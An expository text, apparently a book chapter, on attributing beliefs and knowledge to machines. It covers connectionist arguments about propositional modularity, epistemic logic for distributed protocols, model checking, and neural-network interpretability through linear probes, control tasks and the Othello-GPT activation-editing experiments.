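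### Networks without separate beliefs

People usually talk as if beliefs were separate from one another. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying about where he spent the night, and it makes sense to ask which one he actually used.

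Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this assumption propositional modularity. It means that beliefs are functionally separate states that have contents and help to cause other beliefs and actions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that certain neural networks have no such states, even though the networks have learned facts.

Their Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, of which ten were true. Each proposition had a code of 16 digits, one for each input unit. The first eight digits stood for the animal, and the rest for what it supposedly has:

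| Proposition | Animal | What it has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have fleas | 11000011 | 00111111 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | False |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |

If $x_i$ is the $i$th digit, the activation $h_j$ of each hidden unit and the output $y$ are

$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big) \qquad\qquad y = f\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j\,h_j\Big)$$

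Here $f$ converts a total into an activation, the $w$s and $v$s are weights, and $b_j$ and $c$ are biases, constants that training also sets. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that weren't in its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

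So Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it is reserved for that fact. Every input unit that is on for "Dogs have fur" is also on for "Dogs have fleas", so every weight that carries a signal from the first input also carries one from the second. All four hidden units take part in every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped produce an answer.

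They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a database, the new fact would be one new entry. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and the differences didn't correspond systematically to the added fact. A network trained on a slightly different list would differ again. All these networks contain the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no common feature in their units and weights.

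From this, Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, and such networks describe the psychology itself and not just the machinery beneath it, then people have no beliefs. Beliefs would be like phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once used to explain burning. They didn't claim that memory does work like this, and they expected some readers to argue in reverse that, since people obviously have beliefs, memory must work differently. They also knew that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. They admitted that it is a judgment call whether beliefs would be more like phlogiston or the planets.

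Some critics replied that the network may store its facts separately in a form that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out, and that discovering such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the critics had to show that one was likely. Researchers have since used tools such as linear probes to look for encodings in larger networks, including Othello-GPT, which was trained on moves from the board game Othello.

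Other critics identified the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden-unit activations that the proposition produces, which in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answered that a network has only one such pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the proposition. But people keep countless standing beliefs for years, such as that kangaroos are marsupials.

The critics could say instead that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions can't act independently of one another, whereas Clouseau can use his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Network A only takes in one proposition and gives a verdict. It can't reason from several facts to a conclusion, so a situation like Clouseau's never arises in it.

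Suppose a larger network is given a text about the butler, the hotel and the train, and concludes that the butler is lying. An inspector could alter the activations that carry the fact about the train and see whether the network still reaches that conclusion. This test might show that the network uses the facts separately at that moment, but not that its weights store them separately. Chandler mentions that many people are reluctant to count weights as explicit representations, because a network can't reason about what is in them or judge whether it is true. A language model's weights look more like instructions than beliefs under Cummins's conditions, so anyone who agrees with Chalmers that standing beliefs are in the weights needs a different account of belief.

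One can also question the claim about everyday psychology. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that such arguments assume everyday talk about beliefs is a theory that a better one could replace. If people who talk about beliefs aren't claiming anything about how the brain stores them, no discovery about storage can prove them wrong. Dennett's and Schwitzgebel's views are both consistent with this reply.

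Stich thinks, contrary to Dennett, that beliefs can't be real merely because it is useful to attribute them. In his view, if the best explanations of behaviour turn out to involve sentence-like representations, Fodor was right. If the best explanations involve networks, but beliefs correspond to something in those networks, then beliefs are still real internal states, as Fodor claimed. If nothing in the networks corresponds to beliefs, there are no beliefs.

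Dennett argued that people will still need to talk about beliefs in court and in everyday life, and that such talk has great predictive power. Stich replied that atheists can use the legal term "acts of God" without believing in God, and that discredited theories often make good predictions.

Stich's third outcome leads to his conclusion only if beliefs must be internal states, which Dennett denies. If "belief" is like "dust", as Dennett suggests, it needn't correspond to anything in a theory of the brain. But Stich is right that usefulness isn't enough. The designer's remark about CHESS was useful but might have been wrong about how CHESS would behave in most other situations.

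### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Some systems must have information about their surroundings even if nobody has found it inside them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for agents that pursue many different goals. The proof covers fully observed environments in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. It assumes a limit, called a regret bound, on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of goals. Under these conditions, one can recover an accurate model of the environment from the goals and the agent's choices.

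A simple example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and swings shut again afterwards. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then have it open more than $k$ times. If $X$ is the number of times the door opens, the left button succeeds with probability

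$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.7^{\,i}\; 0.3^{\,10-i}$$

This is about 0.35 when $k$ is 6 and 0.62 when $k$ is 7. A robot that is very good at meeting its goals will therefore press the right button when $k$ is 6 and the left one when $k$ is 7. An observer who sees the robot switch can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside it. A less capable robot might switch a little too early or too late.

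*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything. It also shows that competence at two-part goals, like the one with the buttons, is enough, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal up to a certain length.

The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices carry the information, but not that the agent represents it explicitly. The robot might have a table that lists "right" for every $k$ up to 6 and "left" for every $k$ from 7 up. The table wouldn't contain the number 0.7, and the robot couldn't use the table to answer any other question about the door. The observer would still recover the same probability, because she needs only the robot's choices to work it out. She would be making the information explicit, like someone who works out that $\sqrt[3]{125}$ is 5.

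For a large range of goals, such a table would be enormous. A trained network that met the theorem's conditions would probably have to store the information more compactly, perhaps in a form it could use for many goals. An inspector therefore has reason to look for a model of the environment inside the network, although the theorem does not help her find one. An interpretivist might not need her to look, since interpretivists already work out an agent's beliefs from its goals and choices.

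### What the search would prove

Suppose the inspector finds an item in CHESS's run-time memory that means "the queen should come out early". If CHESS reasons from this item and can revise it, a representationalist would consider the belief attribution nearly verified. A functionalist would also want to know whether the item has the belief's other typical effects, such as making CHESS clear pawns out of the queen's way. Dennett would treat the item as good evidence, but the rest of CHESS's behaviour could still outweigh it. A superficialist would also find the item useful as evidence. If Nilsson is right that machines can use stored statements for unforeseen purposes, the item makes it more likely that CHESS would act as if it held the belief, even in positions that nobody has tried.

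If she finds no such item, Fodor would say that the supposed belief can't explain why the queen comes out, however well it predicts the move. To be sure that there is no such item, she would have to search the run-time states as well as the listing, and consider patterns spread over many parts of the system. That may be possible with a small program, but Ramsey and colleagues couldn't rule out a hidden encoding even in a network with four hidden units. A functionalist would also want her to check whether some grouping of states plays the belief's role, as the states with an odd number of entries do in the log program.

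On Dennett's view, failing to find an explicit representation of the belief doesn't refute the attribution, but learning why CHESS moves its queen out early might. If the inspector discovers that good opponents force the queen out, she can predict that CHESS will keep it back against weak ones. Someone who thought that CHESS believed in early queen moves would predict that it brings the queen out against weak opponents too. If the queen stays back in those games, Dennett would have reason to withdraw the attribution.

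## Proving knowledge claims from a program

Engineers who design communication between computers can sometimes prove that a computer knows something. They often describe computers as knowing things. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a typical remark: once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet of data has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Formal proofs that such designs work had traditionally avoided the word "know", and Halpern and Moses wanted a definition exact enough to use in those proofs.

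### Knowing as ruling out

The definition treats a system as a number of agents, which may be computers, programs or robots, and an environment. An agent's local state is everything it has to go on at a given moment, such as the values of its variables. The environment has a local state too, covering things that belong to no agent, such as messages on their way. A global state lists all the local states at one moment:

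$$g = (l_1, \dots, l_n, l_E)$$

A run is one complete history of the system, and a global state is reachable if it occurs in some run. Agent $i$ knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every reachable global state where $i$'s local state is the same as it is now:

$$K_i\varphi \text{ holds at } g \iff \varphi \text{ holds at every reachable } g' \text{ with } l_i(g') = l_i(g)$$

This version, which leaves out time, comes from Sergot's *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (2008). The standard textbook, *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, uses "interpreted system" for a set of runs together with a record of which basic facts are true at each point.

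The programs that keep track of a door are an easy case. If the switch in the door frame never fails, the bit program has only two reachable global states: the bit is 0 and the door is shut, or the bit is 1 and the door is open. So whenever the bit is 1, the program knows that the door is open. The log program knows this too whenever its log has an odd number of entries. Under the definition, knowledge depends only on which situations can occur with each local state, so the inspector doesn't need to find matching items in the two programs.

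She does have to decide what counts as part of the local state. If it is only what the bit program has in memory now, the program doesn't know how many times the door has moved, but if it includes everything that has happened to the program, the program does know, even though it can't use the information. Halpern and Moses allow both choices, and also mention counting only the instruction the program has reached. That last option suits Cummins's fault-finding system. When the system reaches the capacitor check, it knows that the power supply passed the test, though not that the supply still works.

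### One bit over an unreliable channel

The standard example has a sender, a receiver and a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to the receiver. It sends the bit repeatedly until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until it receives the bit, then sends acknowledgements forever.

Sergot gives the sender four local states, 0, 1, 0-ack and 1-ack, which record the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's three states are 0, 1 and ε, where ε means nothing has arrived yet. The environment plays no part in this version, so there are twelve combinations. The system can reach only six of them, starting from (0, ε) or (1, ε). It can't reach (0, 1), because the channel never turns a 0 into a 1. It also can't reach (0-ack, ε), because the receiver sends no acknowledgement before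 it has the bit.

| Global state (sender, receiver) | Receiver knows the bit | Sender knows that the receiver knows it | Receiver knows that the sender knows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ε) | No | No | No |
| (0, 0) | Yes | No | No |
| (0-ack, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1, ε) | No | No | No |
| (1, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| (1-ack, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the three states in which the bit is 0 need checking, since the other three work the same way. The receiver's local state is 0 in just two reachable states, (0, 0) and (0-ack, 0). The bit is 0 in both, so the receiver knows the bit.

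The sender's local state is 0 in both (0, 0) and (0, ε), so it can't tell them apart. The receiver doesn't know the bit in (0, ε), so in (0, 0) the sender doesn't know that the receiver knows it. After an acknowledgement, the sender's local state is 0-ack. This occurs in only one reachable state, where the receiver knows the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows it.

The receiver, however, can't tell (0-ack, 0) from (0, 0), where the sender doesn't yet know that the bit arrived. So the receiver never knows that the sender knows. It can't learn this from the sender's silence either, because the channel might be losing the sender's messages. The sender would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then the sender wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

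Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack if their only means of communication is a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, and neither will attack if no message gets through. Each delivered message adds at most one more layer of "A knows that B knows", but a coordinated attack requires infinitely many layers. So under any plan that ensures neither general attacks alone, neither ever attacks. The proof relies on the definition of knowledge and holds for every program the generals could follow, including those that nobody has written.

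### How the sender can lose its knowledge

Now suppose the receiver can malfunction by sending an acknowledgement before it has received anything, and that its local state is then ε-fault. The global state (0-ack, ε-fault) is now reachable. The sender's local state there is 0-ack, the same as when nothing has gone wrong, but the receiver doesn't know the bit. So when the sender gets an acknowledgement, it no longer knows that the receiver has the bit.

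The sender's code is unchanged. Even when the receiver works perfectly, the sender lacks the knowledge, because its local state would have been the same if the receiver had malfunctioned.

An inspector who has only the sender's program therefore can't prove that the sender knows anything about the receiver. She also needs the receiver's program and a description of what the channel can do, much as McCarthy's conditions on belief require facts about the world as well as the machine. She must also decide which faults to include. If she allowed for every physically possible fault, such as a stray particle flipping the sender's memory from 0 to 0-ack, the sender would know very little. Engineers reasonably leave most of these faults out, but their proofs then establish the sender's knowledge only on the assumption that none of the excluded faults occurs.

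Some faults are harmless. If the receiver sometimes fails to send an acknowledgement when it should, any acknowledgement that does arrive still shows that the receiver has the bit. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking via ordered binary decision diagrams*, confirmed both results by computer. They also checked a weaker claim, about what the sender knows on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly. Evaluating this claim means ignoring the global states in which the receiver is faulty. The weaker claim holds even when the receiver can send false acknowledgements.

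In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot consider adding a third machine that blocks false acknowledgements before they reach the sender. The sender can then again learn from an acknowledgement that the receiver has the bit, but on the assumption that the third machine is working.

### Machines that store no sentences

Halpern and Moses say that Stanley Rosenschein and one other person independently suggested definitions of this kind to them. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), Rosenschein objected to the usual assumption in AI that a machine knows a fact only if it has stored a sentence stating it or can derive one from other stored sentences. He proposed looking instead at how the machine's states relate to the states of its surroundings over time. If a robot is in a certain state only when the door is open, then in that state it carries the information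 that the door is open. He called this the situated-automata approach.

The resulting knowledge obeys logical laws. Whatever the machine knows is true, and it knows whatever follows from what it knows. It also knows what it does and doesn't know. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* that a machine can satisfy these laws without storing any formulas.

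This gives designers a way to build machines with particular knowledge. The designer specifies in a logical language what the machine should track, and a compiler turns the specification into a circuit. For example, she might specify that a robot must always know whether a door is open, given a pulse each time the door opens or closes. The circuit could be a single flip-flop. The sentence "the door is open" would appear only in the specification, so an inspector wouldn't find it in the robot's circuits, but the designer could still prove that the robot knows when the door is open.

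The original theory allows no errors. If the switch fails even once in a million pulses, no state of the flip-flop guarantees that the door is open, so the robot never knows that it is. A later version allows the connection between state and surroundings to be probabilistic. This fits real sensors better, but someone must decide how strong the connection has to be to count as knowledge.

### Letting a computer check

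Proving these claims by hand is tedious for anything larger than the bit-transmission protocol. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a claim about it and determines whether the claim is true in every reachable state.

To find the states in which the sender knows that the receiver has the bit, the checker first finds the reachable states in which the receiver doesn't have it, which are (0, ε) and (1, ε). It then adds every reachable state that the sender can't tell apart from one of these, which are (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the remaining states, (0-ack, 0) and (1-ack, 1), the sender knows that the receiver has the bit.

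Raimondi and Lomuscio tested their checker, MCMAS, on a puzzle about privacy. Three cryptographers have dined together, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid the bill anonymously. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she can see are the same or different, but if she paid, she says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid.

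MCMAS verified that, in this case, a cryptographer who didn't pay knows that one of the other two did but doesn't know which. The second part is what matters for privacy. Asking her would be a poor way to establish it, because she might lie or have evidence about who paid that she hasn't thought about. The proof shows that she has no such evidence.

The difficulty is the number of states. MCMAS uses logical formulas to describe whole sets of states, rather than listing each state, and stores the formulas as compact diagrams. Even so, checking a claim took 1.2 seconds with three cryptographers, 649 seconds with seven and 9,644 seconds (more than two and a half hours) with eight. Raimondi and Lomuscio attribute the last jump to the software's failure to find a compact diagram in reasonable time.

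By comparison, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens. A checker could cover them all only by using regularities that let it treat huge numbers of texts together. Someone inspecting a trained network would have to discover these regularities, since they aren't put in by a programmer as they are in a protocol.

### From knowledge to belief, desire and intention

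Nobody can know something false, either on this definition or in ordinary English. An inspector who wants to prove that a robot believes the door is open needs a different definition, because beliefs can be false.

Halpern and Moses allow for beliefs by letting someone assign each agent a set of facts that it believes at each point in a run. The set must depend only on what has happened to the agent so far, and the facts in it may be false. But Halpern and Moses don't specify where the assignment comes from. The assignment is like the column of beliefs in the table for McCarthy's thermostat.

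A more promising approach starts from knowledge on an assumption. When the faulty receiver sends a false acknowledgement, the sender "knows", on the assumption that the receiver is working, that the receiver has the bit. The sender is wrong, as someone who believes something can be. Lomuscio and Sergot remark that the label "faulty" could mark any abnormal state, which might provide a model of knowledge that can turn out to be mistaken. An agent would then believe whatever is true in every normal situation consistent with its local state. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* also states the bit-transmission problem in terms of belief, and counts a protocol as a solution if the receiver eventually believes the bit.

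This does allow proofs about false beliefs, but somebody has to decide which situations are normal, because the sender's code doesn't specify them. The sender may well treat false acknowledgements as abnormal, since it stops sending as soon as any acknowledgement arrives. But that is an interpretation of the sender's behaviour in light of its purpose, as Dennett describes, and the inspector can't calculate it from the set of reachable states.

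The same problem is more acute for desire and intention. In the 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed logics for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Their models assign the agent three sets of possible worlds at each moment. Each world branches into the different ways events could go. The agent believes what is true throughout the first set, desires what is true throughout the second and intends what is true throughout the third. Since the sets can differ, a robot can intend to drive through a narrow door and believe that doing so will scratch its paint, without intending to scratch its paint.

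These logics specify much about how the three attitudes should fit together, but not which worlds belong in each set for a given machine. In his doctoral thesis, Michael Wooldridge complained that most logics of belief and desire reveal little about how agents are built and tend to assume that agents reason perfectly. He later argued that a logic of agents should be "computationally grounded", meaning that its models should correspond to the computations of actual programs. Nobody could say how to take an arbitrary program and derive the sets of worlds that Rao and Georgeff's logics need. But for knowledge, the set is just the reachable states in which the agent has its current local state.

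One way around this is to write programs, in a language such as AgentSpeak, that already contain lists called "beliefs", "goals" and "plans". *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2004) describes two model checkers for such agents. According to the paper, both in effect reduce beliefs and other attitudes to predicates, then check how these change over time. Such a check could usefully prove that a delivery robot never drives at a door unless "the door is open" is on its list of beliefs. But the checker would give the same result if the programmer had named the list "wishes", so the result can't show that the items on the list are beliefs.

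Other researchers have tried to define the attitudes in terms of what a program can do. In one model, an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are sets of runs. Leask's *GROVE* models how agents revise their intentions, using constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of their plans. These models have the connection with computation that Wooldridge asked for. However, a program only determines which runs are possible, so someone still has to determine which of them the agent wants. If a programmer wrote out the agent's plans and preferences, an inspector can read them to find out. She can't do this in the same way with a neural network, because training doesn't label anything as a plan.

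### Information that nobody has worked out

Under this definition of knowledge, an inspector can settle a claim about what a program knows with a proof from the programs and the environment. That proof may not show that the program "knows" the fact in the ordinary sense. Halpern and Moses say that there is no single correct account of what it is for a processor to know a fact. For some applications, they would count only facts that appear explicitly in the processor's database, and on that account the log program wouldn't know that the door is open.

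The most obvious mismatch is that, under this definition, agents know all the logical consequences of what they know. A computer that has stored the product of two large primes counts as knowing the primes, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to find them. Sergot explains that an agent knows a fact in this sense if it has enough information to determine it, whether or not it has done any of the reasoning. This definition is often suitable in cryptography, because a designer who can prove that an eavesdropper lacks the information doesn't have to worry about how clever the eavesdropper is. It is less suitable for predicting what a system will do. Newell's account of knowledge has the same flaw, but he offered it only as an approximation.

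Halpern and Moses note that, as a further consequence, even an agent whose local state never changes knows every fact that is true throughout the system. If the model includes only situations in which Paris is in France, then everything in it, even a rock, knows that Paris is in France.

Suppose an inspector takes a language model's activations as its local state and considers only situations in which Paris is in France. She can prove that the model knows Paris is in France, but the same proof works for an untrained model. If she also includes situations in which Paris is somewhere else, the model knows where Paris is only if its weights would have been different in those situations. They probably would have been, since people would have written different things about Paris. But people sometimes write false things, and if the training text could have wrongly placed Paris in France, the model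 doesn't know that Paris is there.

The definition credits the model with too much knowledge about its input text. If the activations in every layer identify the input exactly, as Sutter and colleagues assumed, even an untrained model counts as knowing everything that follows from the text's content or spelling. Halpern and Moses mention that other definitions make knowledge depend on an agent's computing power, so the prime factors would not count as known. Anyone inspecting a neural network for knowledge would need a similar limit.

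Even then, the information might not affect what the system does. Suppose someone deletes the line that makes the sender stop after an acknowledgement. The sender still changes its local state to 0-ack, so with a reliable receiver it knows that the bit has arrived, but it goes on sending the bit forever.

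## Testing whether a neural network uses the information found in it

A neural network may hold information that it doesn't use. For example, an inspector may find a pattern of activations that reliably occurs when a door is open, even though the network's output doesn't depend on that pattern. Researchers use probes to look for the information and interventions to test whether the network uses it.

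### Training a probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, as in the earlier example of the two rotated networks. To train one, an inspector converts this sum, the score $s$, into a probability:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a robot's network has two activations at the layer of interest. The inspector records them in four situations where she knows the state of the door. They are (2, 1) and (1, 3) when it is open, and (−1, 2) and (−2, 0) when it is shut. She starts with both weights at 0, so $p$ is 0.5 for everything. Training then adds $(y-p)\,x$ to the weights for each example, where $y$ is 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one. This adds half of each "open" pair and subtracts half of each "shut" pair, so the new weights are (3, 1). The four scores are now 7, 6, −1 and −6. If a positive score means "open", the probe gets all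 four right. (Real training repeats this step many times with smaller corrections.)

She then tests the probe on four situations she left out of its training. The door is open for (1, 1) and (2, −1), which score 4 and 5, and shut for (−3, 1) and (−1, 4), which score −8 and 1. The probe gets three right. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

With more examples, a score like this would show that the activations carry information about the door. But suppose the only unit in the next layer multiplies the first activation by 0 and the second by 1. The probe relies mostly on the first activation, which the rest of the network ignores. If the inspector changes (2, 1) to (−2, 1), the probe's score falls from 7 to −5 and its classification changes to "shut", while the next unit still outputs 1. Changing the activations and watching the output is called an intervention, and here it shows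 that the network doesn't use the information the probe reads from the first activation.

### When the probe does the work

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. A large enough probe could do well just by recognising individual words and memorising their parts of speech, for example that "dog" is a noun.

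To measure this, Hewitt and Liang made a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
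| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is so good at memorising that its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

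Some papers criticize the use of random labels. The control task gives a word the same label everywhere, even a word like "love" that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right. That result would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes judging a probe by how compactly it lets someone describe the labels, and reports that this needs less tuning than selectivity does.

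Researchers still use control tasks, which work best when they match the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model when copied into a run where it had to answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

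Even if high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, as the recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, the robot's probe could be highly selective and still read an activation that nothing else in the network reads.

### A board inside a list of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to test both whether a network contains certain information and whether it uses it. The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves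 are legal.

The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one without being told the rules or that there was a board. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the first version and 5.17 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, they trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

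They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Network | Linear probe (% wrong) | Probe with a hidden layer (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Even on the network with random weights, a probe gets about three-quarters of the squares right, because the activations preserve some information about which squares the players chose. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helps with that network, but it cuts the error rate to 1.7 per cent on the network trained on random games. If the probe were working out the board by itself, it should have done much better on the network with random weights too.

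Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Instead of black or white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75.0 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in a game gives an accuracy of 61.8 per cent.

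The reason is easy to see in a simplified case, in which one activation is 1 when the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours":

| Player about to move | Activation | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Black |
| Black | −1 | White |
| White | 1 | White |
| White | −1 | Black |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from the activation, but not "black". Whether a piece is black depends on the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. An inspector who had tried only linear probes for black and white could easily have concluded that the network had no accurate record of the board.

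*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks these results against a tougher baseline. The baseline is how well one could predict a square's state from where, when and by whom discs had been played, without working out which discs changed colour. Only accuracy beyond that is evidence that the network keeps track of the changes. The paper finds that the case for a world model (an internal model of the game that produces the moves) holds most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

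### Editing the board

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edits were scored against the same boards. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

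Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of edit with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73.

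This is much stronger evidence than the probes gave, because the predictions changed to the moves that the rules allow on the edited board, even when that board could never have occurred in training. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. It objects to concluding from this that the system understands the world, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng did with some qualifications, unless "understanding" just means using the representation in this way.

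The Othello network may not always work out its moves from the full board. If it always did, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game this order was sometimes reversed, and more often as the game went on. Towards the end, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't require the full board. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves.

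### How an edit can mislead

An edit may push activations to values that they never have in ordinary use. Suppose an activation in the robot's network normally stays between −3 and 3, and a unit in the next layer responds to it only above 10. The inspector adds 12, the unit switches on, and the robot brakes. She might wrongly conclude that the activation normally records whether the door is shut, although it never switches that unit on in ordinary use. To check for this, she can compare the edited value with the normal range and repeat the edit with smaller additions. If the robot brakes only when the value is far outside the range, the edit is little evidence of how the network normally works. She can also try pushes of the same size in random directions to see whether those make the robot brake too.

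Li and colleagues' impossible boards look vulnerable to this, since no real game produces the activations for such a board. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) notes that its own Othello edits have the same property. But activations far outside their normal range would probably produce garbled predictions, which would be very unlikely to match the legal moves for the edited board almost exactly.

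A second kind of failure is harder to spot, because the edit works through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally carries no information. Suppose the robot's network has three activations. The next layer multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results. The robot drives on if the sum is positive.

| Situation | First activation | Second | Third | Output |
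|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door shut | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Door open, after the edit | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In normal running, the third activation alone determines the output. The first carries information about the door but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but it is always 0 unless somebody interferes. The inspector happens to look at the average of the first two, which is a perfect probe because it is 0.5 when the door is open and −0.5 when it is shut. She then edits an "open" run by subtracting 1 from each, which makes their average −0.5 and changes the output to −1, exactly as if the door were shut. Her edit wrongly suggests that the robot uses this average to keep track of the door.

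She would discover this by editing the two activations separately. Changing the first has no effect, while changing the second affects what the robot does, even though the second never varies with the door. She could also hold both at 0 and find that the robot still responds correctly to every door. So she should test what happens when she removes the information, as well as when she replaces it.

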